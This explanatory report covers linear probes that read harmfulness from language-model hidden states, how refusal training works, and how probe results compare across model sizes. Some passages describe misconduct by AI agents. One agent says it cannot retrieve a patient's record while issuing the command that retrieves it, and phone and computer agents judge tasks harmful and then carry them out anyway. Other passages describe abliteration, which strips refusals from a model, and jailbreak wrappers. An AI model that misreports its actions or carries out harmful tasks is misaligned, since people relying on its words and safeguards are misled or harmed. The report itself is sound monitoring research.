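# How language models internally separate harmful from harmless requests, and how this changes with model size

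## Background on requests, hidden states and refusals

An assistant language model answers most requests and refuses some. Its developers train it to refuse when an answer would help someone do harm, and they check the training mainly by reading its replies. Researchers also examine the numbers the model computes while it processes a request. A very simple classifier applied to those numbers can often separate harmful requests from harmless ones, sometimes even when the model goes on to give the harmful answer.

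A harmful request and a harmless one can differ by only a few words. A request to "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home" is about forgery, but replacing "twenty pound" with "stage money" makes it about a theatre prop. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses this example from a large collection of such pairs, in which the two requests differ by a median of seven words.

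If a model refuses the first request, its computation may distinguish forged currency from props, or any mention of printing banknotes may set off a refusal. Trying the second request only partly shows which is true, because a model can also refuse a request that its internal state marks as harmless. If the model answers both requests, we can't tell from the replies whether anything inside it separates them in a way that bears on harm, because such a difference might exist without affecting the replies.

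### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector at every layer, called its hidden state or activation. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers each, so a twelve-token request produces 336 hidden states.

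Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens to the token in question, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector of each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the update as a sum. With a rescaling step left out, it is

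h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ and the other two terms are what that layer's attention and MLP add. The hidden state after layer 20 is thus the token's starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have added to it. The name for this running total is the residual stream. Information that an early layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

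In the models discussed here, attention reaches only earlier tokens. The two banknote requests therefore have identical hidden states at every layer over the words "tell me which printer turns out passable", because their text is the same up to that point. The hidden states first differ at "twenty" and "stage". They still differ at "notes", although that word appears in both requests, because attention has carried the earlier difference forward. A researcher who wants to know what the model has computed about the whole request must therefore read a hidden state at or after its last word.

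### The chat template

The tokens after the last word of a request also matter. A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, including special tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running open models, describes how a template inserts these special tokens, and how two chat models built from the same original model can use different ones. Many templates end with tokens that open the assistant's turn. According to the guide, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it if these tokens are missing.

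Refusal depends on these closing tokens, which follow the user's text, even though they are the same for every request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, with and without the tokens. Llama 3 8B refused 96.0% of the instructions with the tokens and 58.9% without them. Qwen2 7B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 81.3%, and Llama 2 7B's from 100% to 85.3%.

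Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal signal may form only after the model has processed those tokens. The experiment does not establish this, because removing the tokens also puts the model in a format absent from its training, which could change its behaviour for other reasons, and all three models still refused most of the instructions. The result still gives researchers a reason to read hidden states at both the end of the user's text and the end of the template, since the two readings may differ.

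### How training produces refusals

A model begins as a base model, trained only to continue text, and learns to refuse in later training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests with example answers and adjust the model to make each token of the answer more probable, given the text before it. For harmful requests, the example answer is a refusal. Surprisingly few refusals are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, which was often sufficient for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

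Two further stages often follow. Preference training, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one form, uses a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request and makes the first more probable relative to the second. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. A reward from Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, shows what such a scheme can look like. A judge, itself a language model, grades each answer from 1 to 5. For a harmful request with grade g, where 5 means full assistance, the reward is (5 − g)/4, so a clean refusal earns 1 and full assistance earns 0. For a harmless request, where 5 means a fully helpful answer, the reward is (g − 1)/4 and a refusal earns nothing. (If the model also writes out visible reasoning, the reasoning on a harmful request counts for a quarter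 of the reward.)

Latif and colleagues also measured the effect of each training stage, using the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The ordinary chat version did so 3.0% of the time after SFT. The rate rose after DPO and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning, so most of the change came from SFT. The other 61% of the base model's answers should not be counted as refusals, because a model that only continues text can easily produce something useless to a criminal without refusing.

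All of these objectives score text and have no term for the hidden states, so they don't specify what a refusal should depend on inside the model. If every training request about banknotes came with a refusal, a model could score well by refusing whenever banknotes came up. Developers try to prevent this by adding harmless requests that look harmful. The training set in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, pairs such requests with helpful answers. A model that refuses by topic alone then scores worse, but this does not guarantee that it learns the intended rule.

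Deciding whether a reply is a refusal takes care. Zhao and colleagues search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The judge in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) is stricter, and counts a reply as compliance if it gives a warning followed by the harmful information, or a partial answer that includes harmful details. Classification is harder still when models can operate software. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) documents a case that a phrase search would count as a refusal: Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, wrote that it could not retrieve a patient's record without authorisation, but issued the command that retrieved it in the same turn.

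### What model size counts

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Wu and Wei studied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Unlike hidden states, which change with every request, parameters stay fixed while the model runs. Larger models usually have longer hidden states and more layers, so a comparison between sizes involves several differences at once.

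The parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. Wu and Wei found that, for reading safety-related labels from hidden states, these models behave like ordinary models whose size is between the number of parameters used per token and the total, but nearer the total. Parameter count also doesn't reflect training, so a base model and the chat model made from it have the same count even though only the chat model has learned to refuse.

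### Linear separability

If a hidden state held two numbers instead of 3,584, each request could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. The harmful and harmless requests would be linearly separable if a straight line could be drawn with all the harmful ones on one side and all the harmless ones on the other. Real requests rarely separate this cleanly, so researchers measure how well the best line separates them.

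A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. The boundary between its two classes is flat, even when the hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

A flat boundary cannot separate every pair of classes. If the blue points filled a disc and the red points formed a ring around it, a point's position would determine its colour, but no straight line would separate the two colours. A probe with a curved boundary could separate them, but researchers often avoid such probes because their success is hard to interpret. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that a flexible probe may memorise its training examples or infer the label from surface patterns, in which case its accuracy reflects what the probe learned rather than what the model did.

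Flat boundaries also matter because of how the model is built. In the equations that Barez and colleagues give, attention and the MLP both start by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so the next layer could in principle extract in one step whatever a linear probe can extract.

With enough dimensions, a flat boundary can separate two groups of points perfectly even if the points were labeled at random. On paper, a straight line can divide three points into any two groups unless all three lie on one line. In 3,584 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same with 3,585 points, barring similar coincidences. Perfect separation of a thousand requests is therefore unremarkable if the researcher used those same requests to place the boundary. The boundary has to be tested on new requests. The banknote pair also proves nothing by itself, since two different requests nearly always have different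 hidden states. A single boundary that divides thousands of other pairs in the same way would be informative.

A probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present and easy to extract. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) raised what is still the main objection to this method. A probe finds a correlation between hidden states and a property, but does not show whether the property affects the model's output. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may not use it. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to alter the hidden state and check whether the reply changes.

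Barez and colleagues list evaluating a model's safety among the inappropriate uses of probing results, but they accept probes for detection. The distinction is sensible because a monitor that flags forgery needs only a reliable correlation, while explaining why the model answered the forger takes more than that.

### Recognition and behaviour

In this report, a model recognises a harmful request if its hidden states mark the request as harmful. The usual evidence is that a probe places those states on the harmful side of its boundary. Recognition in this sense doesn't imply understanding or awareness. When a request really is harmful, such as the one about twenty pound notes, recognition and behaviour can combine in four ways.

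| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal state marks the request as harmful** | Recognised and refused | Execution failure |
| **Internal state does not mark it as harmful** | Refusal without recognition | Recognition failure |

An execution failure occurs when the model helps despite an internal signal that the request is harmful, and a recognition failure occurs when that signal is missing. The remedies probably differ, since a monitor that reads the signal could detect only the first kind. Refusal without recognition passes any test that checks only replies, but it may depend on a stock phrase or a topic and disappear when the wording changes. Refusing on that basis could also produce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, such as Zhao and colleagues' example of someone asking how to kill the lights in a room.

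Real cases are hard to assign to a cell in the table. Recognition failures are hard to prove because a probe that finds nothing may be a poor probe. Execution failures are also hard to prove, since a probe that responds only to the topic of money printing will give a positive result even when the model has not recognized the harm.

A model's correct judgement that a task is harmful is poor evidence about its hidden states while it carries out the task. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone on 144 harmful tasks and also asked them to judge whether each task was harmful. The agents often judged correctly and carried out the task anyway. The study also found much weaker activity in safety-related neurons during execution than during judgement.

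Agents can also fail because they never see the decisive fact, for example when it is in an email they don't open. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that use a computer, checked for this. In its runs with DeepSeek models, the agent's required path included the page with the decisive fact. The server delivered that page before the decision in every run, but 39% to 87% of the runs still ended in the harmful action.

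Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. The share of unsafe answers fell from 47.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 31.7% at 1.7 billion and 16.4% at 4 billion, but was 18.3% at 8 billion. The two larger models ran at reduced numerical precision, so size was not the only difference between the models. The cause is again ambiguous, since larger models might refuse more because their hidden states separate harmful requests from harmless ones better, or because refusal follows more reliably from a separation that small models already have.

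Telling these apart requires knowing whether harmful and harmless requests become easier to separate as models get larger, and whether the boundary between them reflects harmful intent or a sensitive topic, since the two often occur together. The execution failures also raise the question of why a model sometimes recognizes a harmful request but doesn't refuse it.

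## How a harmfulness probe is built and scored

The same model can look excellent or mediocre at separating harmful from harmless requests, depending on which requests researchers use to fit the probe, which hidden states they give it and how they count its mistakes. These choices therefore partly determine whether larger models appear to do better.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to measure how linearly separable the classes are at a given layer. Fitting a probe doesn't change the model. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects requests labelled harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, records the hidden states at some layer and token position, and fits a direction that separates the two classes. They repeat this at every layer, keep the layer that does best on a second set of requests,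 and test the result on a third.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) applied this procedure to twelve small open models. It took harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of everyday instructions, using 100 of each for fitting and 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless requests. Some came from the same two sources, and the rest came from three sources not used for fitting: HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which contain harmful requests, and XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones.

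Testing a probe on requests from other sources matters because a probe can separate two datasets without detecting harm. Every AdvBench request ends in a full stop, and almost no Alpaca instruction does. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier given only the final punctuation could tell the two datasets apart almost perfectly, and so removed that punctuation from every request before running the models. Leaving it in would especially inflate the scores of a probe that reads the last token, because in AdvBench that token would be the full stop. Subtler differences in style may remain, and testing on new requests from the same two datasets would not reveal them.

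*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble ordinary ones from people who defend computer systems. All the test sets differ in distribution from the training and validation data. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only the validation data.

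### Fitting a direction

Suppose that each request supplies one hidden state, x. The simplest method averages the hidden states of the harmful requests, does the same for the harmless ones, and takes the direction from the second average to the first:

w = (μH − μN) / ‖μH − μN‖

Here μH and μN are the harmful and harmless averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives w a length of 1. A request's score is the projection w · x, which is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by the matching number in w. If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, w would be (1, 0) and the score would be the first number in x.

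The mean difference ignores how widely requests of the same class scatter. If harmful requests are slightly longer on average, and length varies a lot in both classes, w will point partly along dimensions that track length and mostly add noise. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this with

w ∝ S⁻¹(μH − μN)

where S is the covariance matrix within a class, a record of how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. S is hard to estimate, because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and the researcher may have only hundreds of requests.

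Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. They used F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. LDA with the raw S scored 61.3, while the mean difference scored 85.8. Blending S with a much simpler matrix to stabilise it raised LDA's score to 86.3, only half a point above the mean difference.

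Logistic regression instead adjusts w step by step to reduce errors. It turns the score into a probability that the request is harmful,

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and chooses w and the constant b to make a total loss as small as possible. Each harmful request adds −log p to the loss and each harmless one adds −log(1 − p). A harmful request with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.3, so badly misclassified requests have the most influence on w. If a flat boundary separates the fitting data perfectly, the loss keeps falling as w grows without limit. A penalty on the squared size of w, which Wu and Wei use in their last-token probe, prevents this.

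Llorente-Saguer's best results came from a method that works on pairs of requests. It makes the following average, called the soft-AUC, as large as possible:

U(w) = (1 / nH nN) Σ σ(w · (xi − xj))

The sum runs over every pairing of a harmful request i with a harmless request j, where nH and nN are the numbers of each. With 100 requests per class, there are 10,000 pairs. The function σ gives a smooth approximation to the count of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher. The count itself would match the final measure exactly, but it either jumps or stays constant as w changes, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. The search starts from the mean difference and takes up to 300 small steps uphill. On average over the twelve models, the final direction was only 9° from the starting one.

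### Which hidden states to use

The last token is a natural place to look for information about the whole request. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the last token scored 86.3, the average over all tokens 84.1 and the first token 80.6. The first token's score looks surprisingly high, since its hidden state contains nothing about the words that follow. Random directions scored 77.2 on the same data, so differences of a few points are larger than they look.

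The chat template also affects a probe's score. For four tuned models, Llorente-Saguer set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless requests. Last-token probes caught 69.3% of harmful requests without the template and 90.8% with it. Base models have no chat template, so the main comparison across all twelve models used requests without one and pooled over their tokens.

Pooling combines the hidden states or scores of many tokens into one. With a linear probe, averaging the hidden states before scoring gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. The order matters when taking the maximum. Llorente-Saguer took the largest value in each dimension separately, which can combine numbers from different tokens into a vector that no single token has. Scoring each token first and keeping the highest score selects a single actual token. Either maximum can rise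 just because a request has more tokens.

The advantage of taking the maximum is clearest in long texts. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token document score 5 and the others score 0, the average is 0.05 but the maximum is 5. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and that training on long inputs raised the cost more than tenfold. They therefore designed probes that keep the highest-scoring tokens, so that a short harmful passage isn't averaged out. However, one odd token can then cause a false alarm. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the best rule depended on the topic. The last token worked best for classifying environmental text, and max pooling worked best for social and governance text.

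Several methods fall between the average and the maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes one that averages the scores in a sliding window and keeps the highest window, so that a single token has less influence. Another, the attention probe, learns which tokens to weight. In its simplest form the score is

Σ exp(q · xt)(v · xt) / Σ exp(q · xt)

where xt is the hidden state of token t, v gives the token's score and q determines its weight. Both v and q come from training.

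A direction fitted with one way of reading tokens can perform worse with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token, and kept the maximum score (max pooling). AUROC, defined below, fell in all six cases, by up to 0.10 for a truthfulness probe. This doesn't show that max pooling is worse in general, because the study never fitted a direction on all the tokens.

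Wu and Wei's second probe uses every layer and every token, smooths the scores along the text, and takes the maximum. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model it has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for their last-token probe. The last-token probe needs fewer labels to approach its best performance, but the larger probe overtakes it when labels are plentiful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also found that performance fell as its probes used fewer layers. Even an all-layer probe needs little compute. According to the study, one on Gemma 3 27B uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

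Token scores also show which words push a request towards the harmful side. In the heat maps of *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), a probe for employment scams gave its highest scores to manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords. This suggests that the probe picks up relevant content, but a probe that responded only to vocabulary would produce similar heat maps.

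### AUROC and false alarms

AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and three harmless requests 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two harmful requests each outscore all three harmless ones, and the third outscores none. The harmful request therefore scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.67.

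A second probe gives the harmful requests 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the harmless ones 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Each harmful request outscores two of the three harmless ones, so AUROC is again 0.67. But if no false alarms are acceptable, the first probe can catch two of the three harmful requests, using a threshold of 0.5. The second can't catch any, because a harmless request has the highest score.

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use. TPR at 1% FPR is closer to practice because it measures the share of harmful requests caught when 1% of harmless requests are flagged. Llorente-Saguer's soft-AUC directions reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful requests at that setting. The mean-difference directions had an AUROC only 0.007 lower, at 0.975, but caught 70.6%, about nine percentage points fewer.

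Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe that catches 79.7% of the harmful requests flags 797 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Only about 7% of the alarms are correct, so blocking every flagged request would block more than twelve harmless requests for each harmful one.

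A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Another option is to use the probe as a first filter and pass only the uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model on less than 10% of inputs.

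TPR at a low false-alarm rate is also harder to measure than AUROC. With 750 harmless test requests, a 1% rate allows seven or eight false alarms, so a few unusual requests determine the threshold. For one Qwen2.5 model, Llorente-Saguer reports that the probe caught 71.8% of harmful requests at this rate, with a 95% interval from 45.5% to 84.0%. The test set is too small for a meaningful estimate at 0.1%, which would allow less than one false alarm.

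### Results across models

Llorente-Saguer tested twelve models with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. They were a base model, a tuned chat model and an abliterated model from each of four families, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. An abliterated model is a chat model whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction, on which its refusals depend. Soft-AUC directions reached an AUROC of at least 0.970 on every model.

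The average catch rate of 79.7% probably overstates performance on unfamiliar requests, because more than half of the harmful test requests came from AdvBench, which was also used to fit the probes. With Alpaca instructions as the harmless class, the probes caught 86.7% of AdvBench requests but only 59.6% of HarmBench and 65.0% of JailbreakBench requests.

Dedicated safety classifiers varied much more on the same test. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30.4% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. The problem was mainly with XSTest, whose harmless questions look harmful. ShieldGemma caught 15% to 31% of harmful requests when tested against XSTest, depending on where the harmful requests came from, but 80% to 95% when the harmless requests came from Alpaca. Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% and WildGuard 99.6%, so the probes beat one large classifier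 but not the best ones. The probes were faster, adding about 4 milliseconds to a model that was already running, while the classifiers took 50 to 90.

Abliteration, an edit that removes refusals, leaves most of the separation between harmful and harmless requests in place when it is measured at the request's own words. Llorente-Saguer reports that abliterated models match their tuned counterparts within 0.003 AUROC. This holds for the average over the four families, and for directions fitted on a tuned model and then applied to its abliterated version, but some individual losses are larger. With soft-AUC directions, Qwen2.5 fell from 0.988 to 0.981 and Qwen3.5 from 0.979 to 0.974.

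Directions fitted on base models also transferred well to tuned models in three families, with an AUROC at most 0.010 below that of the tuned model's own direction. The exception was Gemma 3, whose base and tuned directions were 73° apart, compared with 17° to 39° in the other families. Its base direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the tuned model, but it detected only 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for the tuned model's own direction. Anyone who monitors a model with a probe should therefore refit or at least retest the probe after further training.

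The table below shows results for mean-difference directions in an extension to larger Qwen3.5 models. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Parameters | Base model | Tuned model | Abliterated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.987 / 81.8% | 0.987 / 82.1% | 0.984 / 78.5% |
| 2 billion | 0.986 / 79.4% | 0.993 / 87.0% | 0.991 / 85.5% |
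| 4 billion | 0.979 / 71.6% | 0.994 / 90.7% | 0.991 / 82.2% |
| 9 billion | 0.992 / 85.8% | 0.995 / 89.3% | 0.991 / 84.6% |

The tuned models improve slightly with size, but the 4-billion base model does worse than the 0.8-billion one. The choice of layer can matter more than any of these differences. The table uses the layer that worked best for the base model on validation data, layer 10 at 0.8 billion parameters. For the tuned model of that size, layer 22 did best on validation data, but using it gives an AUROC of 0.964 and a share caught of 64.2%. The validation set had only 100 requests, from the same two sources as the fitting data, so several layers may have scored almost perfectly on it. The test is also too easy to show much about size, since even the smallest tuned model has an AUROC of 0.987.

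### Two directions in the same layer

Llorente-Saguer also compared two ways of reading the same chat-formatted requests at the same layer in the four tuned models. One took the maximum of each dimension over the content tokens, and the other used the last token of the template. The resulting directions were 73° apart on average, which matches the Gemma 3 result only by coincidence. Each direction classified its own kind of reading with an average AUROC of 0.99.

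Two directions can both separate harmful from harmless requests even if the angle between them is wide. If harmful requests clustered tightly around the point (2, 2) on a sheet of paper and harmless ones around (0, 0), either the horizontal or the vertical position alone would separate them, although the two axes are at right angles. The directions in the experiment do have something in common, since they are 73° apart and two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart. The last-token direction also reached an average AUROC of 0.940 on max-pooled states, and the max-pooling direction reached 0.983 on last-token states.

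A removal test shows that neither probe depends much on the other's direction. Subtracting (w · x)w from a hidden state x removes its component along w. Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction this way and fitted a new one. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 for last-token states, but changed by at most 0.02 for max-pooled states of the same requests. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the paper reports two AUROCs for what appears to be the same removal on Llama 3.2, 0.601 in one table and 0.813 in another. Both are far below the original 0.999.

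A model, or even a single layer, can therefore have more than one harmfulness direction. Removing one may leave another intact, and two studies that report different directions may both be right about their own readings. It is unclear whether the two readings reflect one underlying feature or two. The last-token direction comes from the same calculation that other researchers use to find the refusal direction, so it may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

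### How the score develops through the layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt tracked the last token's hidden state through every layer of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to fit a separate direction and measured the cosine between that direction and the hidden state. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine for harmful requests was near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily to roughly 0.4 or higher. For harmless requests, it stayed near zero or fluctuated.

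Because the direction that best separates the classes changes from layer to layer, the rise shows that this direction accounts for more of the hidden state in later layers, not that a single quantity builds up in the residual stream. Early layers may still separate the classes when scores are near zero, since scores of 0.01 and −0.01 can be perfectly distinguishable. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four families, AUROC was above 0.92 from early layers onwards, but in Qwen2.5 it was below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. Those results used max pooling and easier requests, which may explain why separation appeared so early.

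The probe's score crosses a fixed threshold at different layers for different kinds of harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, it crossed on average at layer 7 for jailbreaks (requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's refusals), layer 14 for direct harmful requests and layer 19 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the score rises steadily for jailbreaks because their intent becomes clear gradually. This is not very convincing, because the intent becomes clear gradually over the jailbreak's words, not over the model's layers, and jailbreaks cross the threshold earlier than direct requests. The probe may instead be detecting the wrapper's unusual style.

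Using scores from all layers improves detection only slightly over using the best single layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 86.3 with all layers, 85.5 with the best single layer and 80.4 with the first ten layers. For OLMo 2 7B, one table lists a 1.8-point gain over the best single layer, but it compares an average over seven test sets with an average over eight. The seven individual gains average 1.0 points.

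Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested whether the direction affects the model's behaviour. They took 200 jailbreak requests that Llama 3.1 8B normally refuses and removed the direction at the layer where the score climbs fastest. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing the corresponding direction at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered refusals only to 89.0% and 88.0%, respectively. This partly answers Belinkov's objection that a probe finds only a correlation, although the study reports no control that removed a random direction at the same layer.

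## How to compare probes fairly across model sizes

The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 24 layers and hidden states of 896 numbers. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. A probe on the larger model therefore has about nine times as many inputs at each layer, and researchers can choose from more than three times as many layers. Either difference could raise the probe's score even if the two models represent harm equally well. The models' training and the number of labelled requests can also distort the comparison.

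### Width

A flat boundary can separate even randomly labelled points if there are enough dimensions. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how far this extends. Suppose n requests each supply a hidden state of d numbers, and no d + 1 of these points lie on one flat boundary, a condition known as general position. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the points harmful or harmless. The number that a flat boundary can reproduce exactly is

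C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)]

For four points on paper, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a straight line can't separate put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

When n is at most d + 1, C(n, d) equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. Even the smallest model has an 896-dimensional hidden state, so a probe fitted on 200 requests can separate them perfectly however they are labelled. Perfect accuracy on those same requests is therefore no evidence that the model represents harm.

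With more requests, the result depends heavily on width. For 2,000 requests in 896 dimensions, only about two labellings in a million are separable, so a perfect fit would be remarkable. In 1,536 dimensions, the width of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, nearly all labellings are separable and a perfect fit is almost guaranteed. These figures are upper limits, because similar requests produce similar vectors and real hidden states are therefore seldom in general position.

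Testing on new requests solves this problem, as long as the test set contains no near-copies of the fitting data. Wu and Wei excluded one public dataset, built from a single template, because 53.6% of its labels leaked between the training and test sets. In their own collection of harmful requests, they always put both members of a pair in the same set.

A wider hidden state might still carry more features that happen to correlate with harm. Wu and Wei's results show how hard it is to separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. They predicted the probe error (1 − AUROC) of held-out models from one measure of size at a time. Across their six datasets, hidden width predicted it about as well as parameter count, with typical prediction errors of 0.219 and 0.216 on a log scale. On their dataset of true and false statements, width was the better predictor, with a typical error of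 0.156 against 0.187 for parameter count.

One way to control for width is to compare two models of the same width. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models both have hidden states of 5,120 numbers. On harmful requests, the all-layer probe needed 5,500 labels on the smaller model and 2,300 on the larger to reach an error of 0.05. Width can't explain that difference, but depth might, since the larger model has 64 layers and the smaller has 48.

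Without such a pair, a researcher can project every model's hidden states down to the same number of dimensions. A random projection multiplies each hidden state by a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between points if enough dimensions remain. Principal component analysis instead keeps the directions along which the hidden states vary most, so it can discard a signal that accounts for little of the variation. This could happen here, because Llorente-Saguer found that harmfulness directions were on average 82° from the leading principal component of harmless requests. Trying several numbers of dimensions is therefore worthwhile.

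The projection must also be chosen without using the labels. Wu and Wei tested a probe that passes hidden states through 16 learned dimensions, but this doesn't equalize the number of dimensions across models, because the probe learns those 16 from the labels and the full hidden state.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe learns arbitrary rules. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

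A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task, which used random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real tags (97.3%) but also scored 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to extract from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise. Two model sizes could differ in the same way.

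Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but this needs some adaptation when the inputs are whole requests. If every request is different and has its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new requests, so the control score will be about 0.5 at every model size. The random labels need to be tied to something that recurs, such as the topic. A researcher could pick a label for each topic at random, for example labeling all requests about banknotes "harmful" and all requests about door locks "harmless", and then test on new requests about the same topics. If the control score rises with model size, part of the gain on the real task may come from topics being easier to recognize.

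*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control. Its probes predict success or failure from a hidden state, but success rates vary with the state's position, so a probe could score well by detecting the position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B. Shuffling labels within each topic would test whether a harmfulness probe detects more than the topic.

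*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task gives it only one tag, so a probe's best strategy is pure memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model's parameters were random, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. This matters when comparing model sizes because a larger model could score higher on the control task if its hidden states preserve more information. Subtracting the control score from the main task score would then penalize the larger model for preserving that information. Reporting both scores is safer than reporting only the difference.

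### Description length and untrained models

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final quality. Suppose that Alice has the labels, both she and Bob have the hidden states, and she wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block at full cost, which is one bit per label when there are two classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total is

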